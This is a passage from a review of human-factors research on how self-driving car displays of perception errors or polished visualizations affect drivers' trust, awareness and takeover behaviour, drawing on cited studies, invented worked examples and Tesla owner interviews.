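
1. The screen shows the error, such as a flickering or missing cyclist.
2. The driver sees it.
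3. The driver concludes that the system is unreliable with cyclists, or on streets like this one.
4. The next time a cyclist appears on such a street, the driver watches more closely and is readier to brake.

In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) reasoned that people who see wrong labels and rapid changes on a self-driving car's display will know when the car is uncertain. The display should then bring their trust into line with what the car can do, instead of just raising it.

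Most experiments on this question have measured how much people said they trusted the car and how aware they felt, but few have measured how often people noticed a failure or prevented a crash. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) argues that favorable ratings are weaker evidence about reliance than how people later monitor a system and respond to its limitations.

### Do cars show their own misses?

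Drivers can't learn from a display about errors that the carmaker doesn't show. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked one simple case in production cars, the dashboard symbol that shows whether lane keeping assist currently detects the lane markings. They used 39,800 seconds of difficult driving in 13 models from Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda. A separate camera device on the windshield monitored the same road and recorded its own confidence in the lane lines.

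The researchers had no access to the cars' internal perception and no record of when the markings were hard to see. So they used the dashboard status, the device's confidence and the driver's steering as three imperfect indicators, and estimated the accuracy of each from how often the three agreed. They estimated that the markings were hard to see in 13 percent of the seconds, and that the status was "not detected" in only 47 percent of those.

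In half of the episodes in which the device's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the status shown to drivers never changed to "not detected". In the other half, it usually changed immediately.

The missing signals coincided with less steady driving. Yang and colleagues looked at seconds when the device's confidence was low, the status was still "detected" and the driver was not controlling the steering. Over the next three seconds, the car's position in the lane varied about 60 percent more than when both the status and the device indicated that the lane was visible.

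The device isn't a perfect reference, because a car with a better camera could have detected markings that the device detected poorly. But the results also varied by carmaker. The one Honda model showed "not detected" in 79 percent of the seconds with poor markings, compared with 46 percent for Toyota and 44 percent for Hyundai. The researchers think part of this difference comes from how each company designs its status display, so more complete reporting should be possible.

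### Do people see the errors?

In 2021, Colley and colleagues ran two online studies of a display that colored each vehicle, pedestrian and signpost by type. In the first study, 32 people watched a simulated city ride in which every object was colored perfectly. In the second, 41 people watched a real drive of about three and a half minutes through the center of Ulm, once with the colors and once without. A leading neural network of the time produced these colors, so the display included the network's real wrong labels and flicker. The researchers kept the flicker to show how uncertain the network was.

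At least one viewer's reaction is consistent with the argument that seeing errors helps people notice the system's limits. The viewer wrote, "The visualization made me realize, how bad the recognition still works." This viewer had trusted the system more without the colors and called that over-trust. Another viewer wanted only outlines, with as little flicker as possible.

*Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) reports more of these comments. The researchers showed 50 people in the United States six eight-minute videos of commutes in Ulm, two a day for three days. The display colored road users and signs, and icons above pedestrians showed whether the software expected them to cross. The errors were again real, although the researchers removed some duplicate detections to reduce flicker.

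Half of the participants wrote comments, and 10 of those 25 described errors. One viewer noticed that the software missed several people at a bus stop and didn't identify a moped rider until almost the end. Another saw it mark a statue as a person. These viewers had compared the software's markings with the street, as a supervising driver would have to. But the colors were overlaid on the street scene, and the viewers had no other task. In the E-Class experiment, where the symbols were on a separate instrument cluster, most people struggled to recognize that the car hadn't detected a vehicle ahead.

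People can also notice errors that they hear. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), 39 people took three simulated rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality headset. The car announced what it had detected and why it was stopping or moving. On one ride it used vague terms such as "vehicle" and "road user", which hid any mistakes about what kind of vehicle or road user it had detected. On the other two it used specific terms, and the researchers made 1 of 22 announcements wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. For example, the car called a pedestrian a cyclist, or announced that a green traffic light was switched off. None of the errors affected the driving.

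| Average result | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Feeling of wanting to take over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses to signal confusion, anxiety or feeling unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers clearly noticed when half of the announcements were wrong. When only one was wrong, they felt about as safe and as anxious as they did with the vague announcements. The researchers derived the lower error rate from published results for perception software, so it is the more realistic one. A driver might have to hear or see many such errors before they had any effect.

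Vague wording could also make the car seem more capable. One passenger felt that the car understood its surroundings better when it used general terms, because those explanations were correct. On average, though, people didn't feel significantly safer with vague announcements than with specific ones.

### What does a missing figure mean?

How strongly a missing cyclist suggests a real miss depends on how often the display leaves out objects that the planner knows about.

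In an invented example, the planner misses 2 percent of objects. A raw display leaves out 95 percent of the objects the planner has missed, and 5 percent of the rest because of brief gaps in detection. A smoothed display leaves out only 40 percent of the missed objects, because it keeps drawing some that the planner has lost. But it also leaves out just 0.5 percent of the rest. For 10,000 objects, the results are:

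| | Raw display | Smoothed display |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, and the planner missed it | 190 | 80 |
| Left out, but the planner knew about it | 490 | 49 |
| Drawn, but the planner missed it | 10 | 120 |
| Drawn, and the planner knew about it | 9,310 | 9,751 |

The planner missed 190 of the 680 objects left out of the raw display (28 percent) and 80 of the 129 left out of the smoothed display (62 percent). An object's absence from the smoothed display is therefore a more reliable warning that the planner missed it.

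The raw display gives more false alarms, but the planner is less likely to have missed an object drawn on it. The planner missed 10 of the 9,320 objects drawn on the raw display (0.1 percent), compared with 120 of 9,871 (1.2 percent) on the smoothed display, so the smoothed display gives more false comfort.

Switching from the smoothed display to the raw one reveals 110 more of the planner's misses but adds 441 false alarms, about four for each extra miss. That could be worthwhile if the driver responds by watching the cyclist more closely, which takes little effort, but not if the driver brakes hard every time, since a car behind might hit them.

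The raw display also loses its advantage if false alarms lead drivers to ignore it. If drivers responded to every missing figure on the smoothed display, they would catch 80 of the planner's misses. To catch as many on the raw display, they would have to respond to at least 42 percent of the missing figures.

The false comfort of seeing a cyclist on the screen is dangerous if it leads the driver to relax, but not if the driver keeps watching the real cyclist.

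As perception improves, drivers encounter fewer dangerous errors, but an object's absence from the display also becomes weaker evidence that the planner missed it. If the planner missed 0.2 percent of objects instead of 2 percent, and the other rates stayed the same, the share of omissions that were real misses would fall to about 4 percent on the raw display and about 14 percent on the smoothed one.

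The lane symbols that Yang and colleagues studied gave both false alarms and false reassurance. Only 30 percent of the seconds marked "not detected" had markings that were hard to see, so false alarms were about as common as on the invented raw display. Of the seconds marked "detected", 8 percent had poor markings, so false reassurance was more common than on the invented smoothed display. The recordings came from difficult driving, where poor markings are common, so an even smaller share of the "not detected" signals would be correct on ordinary roads.

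Honda's figures were both better, at 67 percent and 1 percent. Poor markings were also rarer in the Honda recordings, which partly explains the low rate of false comfort. Still, a carmaker may be able to reduce both false alarms and false comfort by matching the display more closely to what the system perceives. The trade-off in the invented example arises when designers only change how heavily they filter the same detections.

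### Do people take the errors as limits?

If visible errors teach people a system's limits, people who see the errors should give more accurate answers about what the system can do. The existing studies mostly show that people's ratings changed, without checking whether the ratings became more accurate.

In the 2021 real-footage study, average trust was 3.31 without the colors and 3.32 with them. Viewers felt more aware of the situation with the colors, scoring 21.0 on average compared with 16.6 without them. They also rated the car's ability to recognize objects higher, even though the colors contained visible mistakes.

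Viewers may have noticed the system's limits even though they gave higher ratings with the colors. Without the colors, they had to guess what the car could recognize. If they guessed too low, a display that was right most of the time should have raised their ratings. Colley and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with the network's accuracy on the video, so it is unclear whether the colors made the ratings more accurate.

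Results from the simulated ride with perfect colors hint that errors hold trust down. Average trust in that ride was 4.29 without the display and 5.17 with the most complete windshield version, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Perhaps a flawless picture raises trust and visible mistakes cancel the increase, which would support raw displays. But the two studies had different participants and rides, so the comparison is weak.

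In the three-day study, trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, and people also felt safer, although the software hadn't improved. Their ratings of their own awareness didn't change. Jansen and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure may have given people more realistic expectations, but higher trust in the same software could equally mean that they had become too trusting. Six rides without an accident might have raised trust with any display, and no group watched the videos without the graphics.

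Some viewers thought the software did worse in the dark. One wrote, "At night the sign detection was very messy". Yet average trust was slightly higher after the evening rides (3.73) than after the morning ones (3.69). If detection was worse in the evening, trust should have been lower. However, the evening ride always came second, so growing familiarity may explain the difference.

In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of display on real roads. Computer graphics added to passengers' view showed what the car perceived, where its attention was directed, or both, either constantly or only in risky situations. Showing what the car perceived improved ratings of trust, safety and awareness without adding mental burden. These ratings are more credible than those from people watching a video at home, because the passengers were in real traffic. But the participants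 weren't driving, and feeling more aware doesn't mean they would spot an object the car had missed.

### Do drivers step in sooner?

Several experiments have measured what people do when partial automation fails without warning. In *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler, 2021), 52 people took a partially automated city drive in a simulator. One group had windshield graphics that placed information where it applied on the road, and the other had a baseline display. Each person experienced one failure of speed control and one of steering, both without a request to take over.

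Drivers with the windshield graphics took over significantly sooner and crashed less often. Among those who avoided a crash, takeover quality was about the same in both groups. Many people crashed with either display, so the researchers concluded that automated city driving needs a further safeguard.

This is good evidence that a display can help during a malfunction, but it doesn't show that visible errors were the reason. Drivers with the graphics also spent less of their time looking at the instrument cluster, so they may simply have been looking at the road when the failure began.

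The same drivers also trusted the system more, although they had just experienced two failures, so higher trust and fewer crashes can go together. Two 2013 experiments summarized by Colley and colleagues show that trust ratings predict behavior poorly. Both gave drivers an abstract indication of the automation's uncertainty. In the study by Beller and others, drivers took over with more time left before a collision, and their trust rose. In the study by Helldin and others, drivers took over faster, but their trust fell.

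The experiment in *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, April 2026) comes closest to testing a display that reveals when the system misses something. Forty-eight drivers each supervised a simulated Level 2 car through six failures, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle and a parked car pulling into the lane. On the windshield, 12 drivers saw boxes around detected objects, 12 saw the planned path, 12 saw both and 12 saw neither. During a failure, the boxes left out the hazard and the planned path ran into it.

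These conditions were unusually favorable to the argument for raw displays. The researchers placed the boxes directly on the road scene and designed them to be stable and free of flicker, so a missing box was a much clearer sign of trouble than on a real raw display. The drivers had also practiced with one silent failure, so they knew the car could miss things.

Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness 0.61 points higher on a seven-point scale than drivers with no display. Across all groups, drivers took over successfully in about 85 percent of the failures, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on that rate. With only 12 drivers per group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

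The researchers did find an indirect effect. Drivers with a display rated their awareness higher, and drivers with higher ratings were more likely to take over in time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays help by improving awareness. However, drivers gave these ratings after each event, when they already knew the outcome. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may feel more aware because they succeeded. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

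The trust results are harder to reconcile with the idea that people treat visible errors as signs of the system's limits. Drivers who were shown the planned path saw it run straight into hazards, yet they trusted the car more than drivers who saw no graphics. Trust scores ranged from 0 to 91, and the average was about 16 points higher with the path alone and about 21 points higher with the path and boxes together. Showing only the boxes didn't raise trust significantly.

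A wrong path may be easier to act on than a missing box. Swain, Kaye and Rakotonirainy (2023) showed 394 Australian drivers photographs of traffic with a planned path that was either safe or unsafe, and asked whether the driver needed to intervene. With the path, people chose correctly 87 percent of the time. Boxes around the road users the car had recognized made no significant difference. A path that runs into a pedestrian shows what will happen if nobody brakes, whereas a pedestrian without a box only suggests that something may be wrong. But people could not judge speed from the photographs and had no other task, and the question prompted them to look for danger.

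### From knowing a limit to acting on it

Drivers may understand a limit and still not act on it. In a test described in the Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024), almost 30 percent of drivers let the car crash into an object in the road. They said afterward that they had seen it coming but trusted the car to deal with it until it was too late. A safety expert in the article says some people do this even when the manual clearly states that the car can't see such objects and includes pictures of them.

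A raw display might convince drivers of the system's limits where a manual doesn't, because they see the error happen in their own car. None of these experiments tracked whether drivers who saw the system miss one cyclist supervised it more closely near the next.

A few signs suggest that errors can make people watch the road. In the study by Omeiza and colleagues, one passenger on the ride with 12 wrong announcements wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to check the car's decisions. On average, passengers' gaze on that ride also stayed closest to that of a researcher who had kept watching the lane and the relevant road users. This would fit closer supervision, but the routes differed between rides, and the paper's discussion describes the opposite gaze pattern. That ride's error rate of 50 percent was also far higher than any carmaker would accept in a car it sells.

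The lane-keeping recordings show no comparable response in drivers' steering. Drivers made a strong steering input 1.65 times as often after "not detected" as after "detected", but the difference disappeared once Yang and colleagues accounted for how sharply the road required the car to turn. The drivers were apparently responding to the road rather than the symbol. They may have watched the road more closely after seeing the symbol, but steering data can't show that.

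### Needless distrust and learned indifference

One objection to raw displays is that people will distrust a car because of errors that don't affect its driving. In *What did my car say?* (2025), a simulated driving study with 232 people, errors in a car's explanations made passengers less comfortable relying on it and less confident in it. They also rated its driving ability lower, although the driving was the same. The passengers in the virtual-reality rides also became more anxious about errors that never changed what the car did.

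Their reaction may be sensible in some cars. A system that can't distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist may predict the person's movements badly in a harder situation, even if this hasn't caused problems so far. The reaction is less justified when only the explanation or graphics are wrong, as with Waymo's half-drawn cars. People who see an error usually can't tell which kind it is.

The consequences also depend on the person's role. A robotaxi passenger who worries about harmless flicker has a less pleasant ride and gains nothing. A supervising driver who worries about it may watch the road more carefully, but may also brake for no reason or stop using a function that works well.

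The opposite objection is that drivers will learn to ignore the flicker. Yang and colleagues note that drivers can lose trust in a signal after repeated false alarms, and then disregard it or turn the function off. In the three-day study, 9 of the 25 people who commented complained about clutter or flashing, and one reported headaches. Another still found the indicators distracting on the second day but was getting used to them. People who get used to flicker may have learned which errors matter, or they may no longer notice any. Either could have contributed to the rise in trust.

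Both objections could apply to the same driver at different times. In the first week, a cyclist flickering on the screen may make the driver brake unnecessarily. After a few hundred harmless flickers, the driver may not react when the system loses track of a cyclist and the figure disappears.

Designers could show errors more selectively. One participant in the three-day study suggested highlighting every pedestrian, so that viewers know the car has registered them, but adding a further mark only to those who are crossing. A supervising driver could still compare the screen with the street, and the constantly changing predictions would mostly disappear. The designer would still have to decide how long a highlight stays after the last detection. Removing it quickly could alarm drivers over brief gaps in detection, while keeping it longer could reassure them that the car still detects someone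 it has lost.

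## Does a clean, convincing picture lead to over-trust?

Critics of tidy displays worry about highlights that stay on the screen too long. They also worry that smooth motion and detailed models may make the whole system seem more capable when only the graphics have improved, and that a driver may assume the car will avoid anything shown on the screen, such as a cyclist.

Drivers could easily come to believe this, because it is nearly always correct. In the invented example of 10,000 objects, a driver who relaxed whenever the smoothed display showed a figure would see, on average, about 82 drawn objects for each one the planner had missed.

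Whether drivers think this way is uncertain. The boxes in Swain and colleagues' photographs didn't make people significantly worse at judging when to intervene, but that is only weak evidence against the worry.

### When is more trust too much?

Suppose researchers ask drivers how many of the next 100 cyclists their car will handle without help. The answers below are invented.

| | Car that handles 95 of 100 | Car that handles 75 of 100 |
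|---|---|---|
| Average estimate with a plain picture | 85 | 75 |
| Average estimate with a polished picture | 95 | 85 |

The polished picture raises both estimates by 10. This corrects distrust of the better car and creates over-trust in the worse one. A study of a single car of unknown reliability would show the same rise, but not whether it corrected distrust or created over-trust. It would be worse still if drivers with the polished picture estimated 95 for both cars, because they would no longer distinguish a good system from a poor one.

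To test for over-trust, a study therefore needs a system whose reliability the researchers know, and preferably vary, and a measure of whether trust tracks that reliability. Ordinary trust ratings are useful only for comparisons. No point on a five-point scale corresponds to handling 75 cyclists out of 100, so an average rating alone can't show that people trust a car too much.

People's trust ratings can also follow the automation's reliability when their behavior does not. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) had 42 people watch 30 videos of takeover situations with automation that was 95, 80 or 70 percent accurate. One group started out trusting the automation too much and the other too little. Both groups quickly adjusted their ratings to its accuracy, but their behavior still depended on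 their initial level of trust.

### Trust in a miniature world

The most direct support for the claim that a tidy picture raises trust comes from an experiment that used no automation. In *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving*, Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues (2017) parked a Volkswagen Passat in a garage and projected films of city driving onto the wall in front of it. Thirty people, with an average age of 26, sat in the car and pressed a button on a phone to start each "automated" drive. A tablet reflected in a thin pane of acrylic served as a head-up display.

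Each person took three seven-minute drives, with a different display each time. One was a "world in miniature", which the researchers based on Tesla's display and extended with city features such as intersections. Another was a cartoon chauffeur, who glanced at nearby objects and traffic lights and sometimes turned around to smile. The third showed only the car's turn signals.

| | Miniature world | Chauffeur | Turn signals |
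|---|---|---|---|
| Trust right after the drive (0–4) | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Perceived safety right after the drive | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| People who would choose it for their own car | 18 | 6 | 4 |

The differences in trust right after each drive were not statistically significant, although people felt significantly safer with the miniature world than with the turn signals. They clearly trusted the miniature world most and the turn signals least only when they compared all three displays at the end. Haeuslschmid and colleagues think the comparison made people reflect on the differences. An owner normally uses one display, so the earlier ratings are probably closer to everyday use than the final comparison, which is more like test-driving several cars before buying one.

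The displays did not justify the extra trust, because they contained no information about any car's perception. The researchers had driven the filmed car themselves and animated the displays afterward to match the films. In a real car, a display that keeps matching the street is some evidence that the software detects things well, so it's understandable that the participants were impressed. But the researchers could have added the same animation to a film of a car that often failed to brake for cyclists.

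The driving was the same quality with every display. Each film included an unexpected event, such as a car ahead stopping suddenly, but the supposed automation never failed, so people had no reason to lower their trust. The experiment therefore can't show whether the miniature world would have kept trust high when it should have fallen. Haeuslschmid and colleagues also wanted to help newcomers trust cars that need no supervision, rather than to study over-trust.

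People trusted the miniature world more than the chauffeur in the final comparison, although both displays reacted to the same events. The researchers suggest that the miniature world conveyed competence, which mattered more than friendliness. But it also showed the road layout and other cars, so the displays differed in content as well as looks, and the comparison provides only limited evidence about the effect of style. Some participants felt safer with no display at all.

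### Over-trust without a picture

Colley and colleagues concluded from their 2022 study of the drive through Ulm that people trusted automated cars too much. Their main reason was that viewers of the plain video rated the car as highly as the other viewers did, and higher on some measures.

Colley and colleagues thought viewers of the plain video might have known enough about automated cars to trust this one the right amount, or might have trusted it without understanding how it worked. Participants reported only medium interest in automated cars, so the researchers thought they were unlikely to know much about the technology and chose the second explanation. The researchers also pointed out that several ratings fell when the graphics revealed flicker and mistakes.

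A question about interest is weak support for this conclusion. The researchers didn't test what viewers knew, and viewers may have been judging only the driving, which went smoothly. The neural networks behind the graphics analyzed the film afterward and played no part in the driving. Their mistakes show what such software could do at the time, but not that the car in the film deserved less trust.

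None of the eight versions had error-free detections, so even if the researchers are right, their result isn't evidence against clean pictures. It suggests people may assume a car perceives well until they see otherwise. In that case, removing a misleading picture would not be enough to prevent over-trust. Colley and colleagues doubt that carmakers will show customers detection errors, and suggest using videos like theirs online to teach the public about the technology's limits. They see this as a remedy for "autonowashing", marketing that makes automation seem more capable than it is.

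### Boxes, colors and complacency

Over-trust matters mainly because it may lead to complacency, in which people neglect to check the automation. In *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) looked for complacency in people acting as remote assistants. A remote assistant helps a Level 4 car from a distance after it has reached its limits and stopped.

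In an online study, 114 people each saw seven computer-generated scenes from the car's front camera, such as an accident blocking an intersection. One group saw boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, a second saw them filled in with red or yellow, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The researchers call the coloring saliency mapping. That term usually means a heat map of the pixels that influenced a neural network, but here the color covered the whole vehicle or pedestrian. The markings were always correct.

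| Average score (1–5) | No markings | Boxes | Colors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | 2.82 | 2.75 | 3.14 | 3.03 |
| Trust | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.20 | 3.16 |

Trust, understanding and situation awareness did not differ significantly across the four groups. Complacency differed slightly overall, but no two groups differed significantly from each other.

Even the direction of the effect is unclear, so the study gives no basis for calling colors or boxes riskier. The complacency scores are highest with colors and lowest with boxes, but Brandt and colleagues write in their discussion that complacency was lowest with colors or no markings and higher with boxes. Reversing the scale wouldn't resolve this, because people who saw both markings would then be less complacent than people who saw none.

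Little of this carries over to drivers. A remote assistant sees a stopped car's surroundings through a camera and has time to think, while a supervising driver sees the street directly and may have a second or two to act. The participants answered questions about their attitudes to monitoring, and because the detector was perfect, they had no missed pedestrian to catch or overlook. Still, the flawless markings didn't raise trust, so a clean display doesn't automatically do so. Brandt and colleagues suggest that the participants may have found the scenes too ordinary for the markings to be useful.

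### Does polish matter on its own?

To isolate the effect of polish, researchers would have to change only the look of a display. *The DAUX Framework* (Frison, 2020) describes an experiment that comes close, but the screen was for phone calls, music and air conditioning and did not show the car's surroundings.

Forty-eight students supervised a Level 2 car in a moving-base driving simulator. On each five-minute drive, the car approached 12 slower vehicles at 120 km/h. It detected all 12 for half of the students but missed 3 for the others, who had to brake to avoid a crash. Each student drove with four versions of the screen, which was either attractive or ugly and either worked properly or needed several taps for each command.

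| Change | Effect on trust | Effect on distrust |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects all 12 vehicles instead of 9 | +1.36 | −1.22 |
| The screen works properly | +0.34 | −0.30 |
| The screen is attractive | Not significant | −0.28 |

On seven-point scales, an attractive screen reduced distrust by nearly a quarter as much as perfect detection did, even though the look of a music menu doesn't show how well a car detects traffic. Frison reports no sign that the effect depended on how reliable the car was, so a good-looking screen seems to have made people less wary even of a car that missed one vehicle in four. One student trusted the car with the attractive, working screen most "because the AV performed best here", although it had performed equally well on every drive.

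This is the best evidence that appearance can change trust for no good reason, but the experiment may have exaggerated the effect. The researchers repeatedly asked students to judge the car as a whole, which invited them to include the screen, and each student could compare all four versions. The effect on supervision is also unclear. When the car missed vehicles and the screen worked, students pressed the brake for less time if the screen was attractive than if it was ugly, but they didn't brake significantly less often or less hard. A shorter press doesn't necessarily mean less supervision.

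A polished picture of the road might have a larger effect, because drivers have a better reason to connect it with the car's perception, or a smaller one, if drivers can see that it doesn't match the street.

Research on realistic images in settings other than driving is mixed. Unlike the target-detection study that Lee and See reviewed, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) found that realism had no direct influence on trust in the display. The display's cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones. When the cues were only partly reliable, people noticed more of the unexpected targets that appeared alongside a cued object. A driving display that is nearly always right could similarly make drivers less likely to notice what it leaves out, whether or not it looks realistic.

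### Explanations with nothing in them

Another way to separate appearance from information is to give people explanations that contain no information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues did this with a mock-up of a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

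People who read the empty explanations gave trust ratings similar to those of people who read real ones, and mostly higher than those of people who read none. Explanations also affected choices. Participants were planning meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four out of ten did in each of the other groups. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, and the stakes were lower than in driving.

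Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, make a similar argument using a chess assistant. Their empty explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", while a useful one was that a pawn attacked the king and rook at once. They conclude that most explanations make users more satisfied, whatever their quality, so doing better than no explanation proves little. Many studies of car displays make this comparison. A better baseline for a car might be an equally polished animation with no information about the road.

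Poor explanations can also make people underestimate a system. In an image-recognition experiment by Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System*, people significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A raw display could have this effect if viewers take its flicker as a sign of incompetence.

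### An experiment that would settle it

The studies so far compare a picture with no picture, or one kind of information with another. No published experiment appears to vary how polished a rendering of the environment looks while keeping the system's performance and the displayed information fixed. None appears to test drivers with a generated video view such as Reality View.

A suitable experiment could compare three displays in a driving simulator, one showing gray blocks, one detailed models and one a realistic street. All three would use the same list of detections, so a cyclist missing from one would be missing from the others, and each figure would appear and vanish at the same moment in all three. The planned path would be equally bright and wide in each, because otherwise the realistic display might also differ in how easy the path was to see.

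Some participants would supervise a car that handles nearly every hazard, and others would supervise one that fails more often. Each person would use only one display, to avoid the side-by-side comparison that produced the clearest results in the garage. After some practice, participants would estimate how many of the next 20 hazards the car would handle. The researchers could compare that estimate with the car's true record, which they can't do with a trust rating.

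The main measure would be how often and how quickly drivers stepped in when the car failed. Some failures should involve a cyclist who is missing from the screen, and others a cyclist who is shown on the screen but whom the car doesn't respond to. If a polished display makes people believe the car will respond to everything it shows, drivers who see the realistic street should react later to the second kind of failure. Eye tracking could show whether they were watching the road, the screen or neither.

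In a test of over-trust, it would be important to have people supervise the car. Gajos and Glassman found that people's results on artificial tasks, such as predicting what an AI would decide, did not predict their results when they made real decisions with its help.

*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes an online experiment that has several of these features. In it, 239 people supervised a simulated Level 2 car and pressed the space bar when they wanted to take over. The researchers varied the car's reliability, the visibility and the graphics on the road scene, and asked for ratings of trust and reliability after each intersection. They were modeling how trust changes over time, and the graphics differed in what they showed, not in how polished they looked.

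The experiment would also need enough driving for people to see the car succeed and fail. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception and System* (2025) describes a study that influenced people's initial trust by changing how risky the car seemed. This had no significant direct effect on trust after the drives, but errors by the car clearly lowered it. The look of a display may likewise matter most to new owners, and matter less once they have seen mistakes. That could take months if serious mistakes are rare.

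### The case for clean pictures

One argument for clean pictures is that drivers read them faster, which leaves more time to watch the road. A screen that is hard to use has the opposite effect. In Frison's experiment, several students complained that the unreliable screen distracted them from monitoring the car.

Too little trust is also a problem. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), a simulator study, concludes that drivers fail to make full use of automation because they don't trust it, and that supporting their situation awareness can help.

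A general rise in trust sometimes improves results. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted* (2020) discusses an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan in which people became more willing to accept an AI's predictions, whether right or wrong. Their decisions still improved overall because the AI was much more accurate than they were.

That argument is weaker for a supervising driver, who is there mainly for the occasions when the system is wrong. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, found the same trade-off in a visual search task with an augmented-reality headset. The most effective cue was also the one that people more often followed blindly when it was wrong. Someone searching for targets benefits whenever such a cue is right. A driver gains little from a more compelling picture when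 the car correctly draws a cyclist and slows down, but could lose a great deal if that picture makes a missing cyclist harder to notice.

But a picture can be clean without being realistic. Waymo replaced its half-drawn cars, which wrongly suggested poor perception, with plain solid shapes, without adding details such as brickwork or reflections. If clean pictures are useful mainly because drivers can read them quickly, a simple diagram may provide most of the benefit with less risk that drivers will mistake it for a view of the street.

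## What do Tesla owners learn from the picture?

Tesla owners use the display for months, while people in the experiments used one for a few days at most, and owners can compare what it shows with what their car does on roads they know. Researchers have seldom asked owners about the display directly, so most of owners' remarks about it come from conversations about trust, safety or switching the automation off.

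### Who the owners were

Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns surveyed Tesla owners in April and May 2016, when Autosteer was about six months old. They recruited 162 participants through online forums and social media, and 121 finished the survey (Dikmen, 2017, *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles*). Ninety-four percent were men, and more than half called themselves expert computer users. On average, they rated the usefulness of the Autopilot display at 4.04 out of 5.

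Among the Autopilot users, 62 percent had seen the car do something unexpected. About three-quarters of the 91 incidents they described involved lane detection, such as the car trying to take an exit ramp. Almost all the drivers took over, and most switched Autopilot back on once the problem had passed. An owner who looked at the display only to check that Autopilot was on could also have called it useful, so the high rating doesn't mean that it warned drivers of these problems.

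The largest set of interviews comes from Delft University of Technology. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe 103 interviews with drivers from online Tesla communities, held from February to June 2022 and lasting 78 minutes on average. Ninety-one percent of the drivers were men, and 30 percent were engineers. They had used Autopilot for 27 months on average, and 82 percent also had FSD Beta, typically for about eight months. Tesla had chosen the FSD Beta testers, favoring people such as presidents of owners' clubs and drivers with a high safety score. Even so, some of the drivers hung weights on the steering wheel so that Autopilot would detect hands on it.

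For *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024. The participants, recruited through social media and referrals, had all used the system for at least six months, and 15 reported using it at least 90 percent of the time.

### Reassured by the screen

*I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024), another paper based on the Delft interviews, contains the clearest remarks about the display. One owner felt safer because the screen showed what the car perceived, "compared to blindly believing". On a road trip, the same owner tried to change lanes, felt the steering wheel resist, and saw that the car had detected another vehicle. If the owner saw this on the screen, the picture explained resistance the owner could already feel, which is much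 better evidence than a picture alone.

Another owner would trust version 10 of FSD Beta more than version 9 "just because it shows so much more on the screen". That is weaker reasoning, because a fuller picture may come from better graphics. The same owner also used a sounder test, trying each update on the same stretches of road. If the system did something really bad on a stretch a few times, they stopped using it there until the next update.

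Across the whole group, the amount of detail on the screen can't have been the main influence on trust. FSD Beta had introduced a more detailed picture, but only 42 percent of participants trusted the system, compared with 93 percent for Autopilot. Some participants also found the visualizations demanding to look at and distracting while driving.

Nordhoff and Hagenzieker tried to measure such links by counting words. Terms for transparency occurred near expressions of high trust nine times and never near expressions of low trust. But one of the transparency terms was "visibility", which drivers also use when they talk about fog and rain, so the count is weak evidence about the display.

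*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, a 2026 paper on driving systems, is more optimistic than this evidence justifies. It describes Tesla's interface as communicating the vehicle's "thoughts" and building trust by showing its next action in advance. Owners do value advance notice. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalyzed 99 of the Delft interviews and quote a driver who gained confidence in Autopilot's lane changes by confirming each one before it happened. But that driver was learning from each proposed lane change and its result. The figures on an end-to-end car's screen come from a separate output, so they don't show the car's reasoning.

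### When an object is missing

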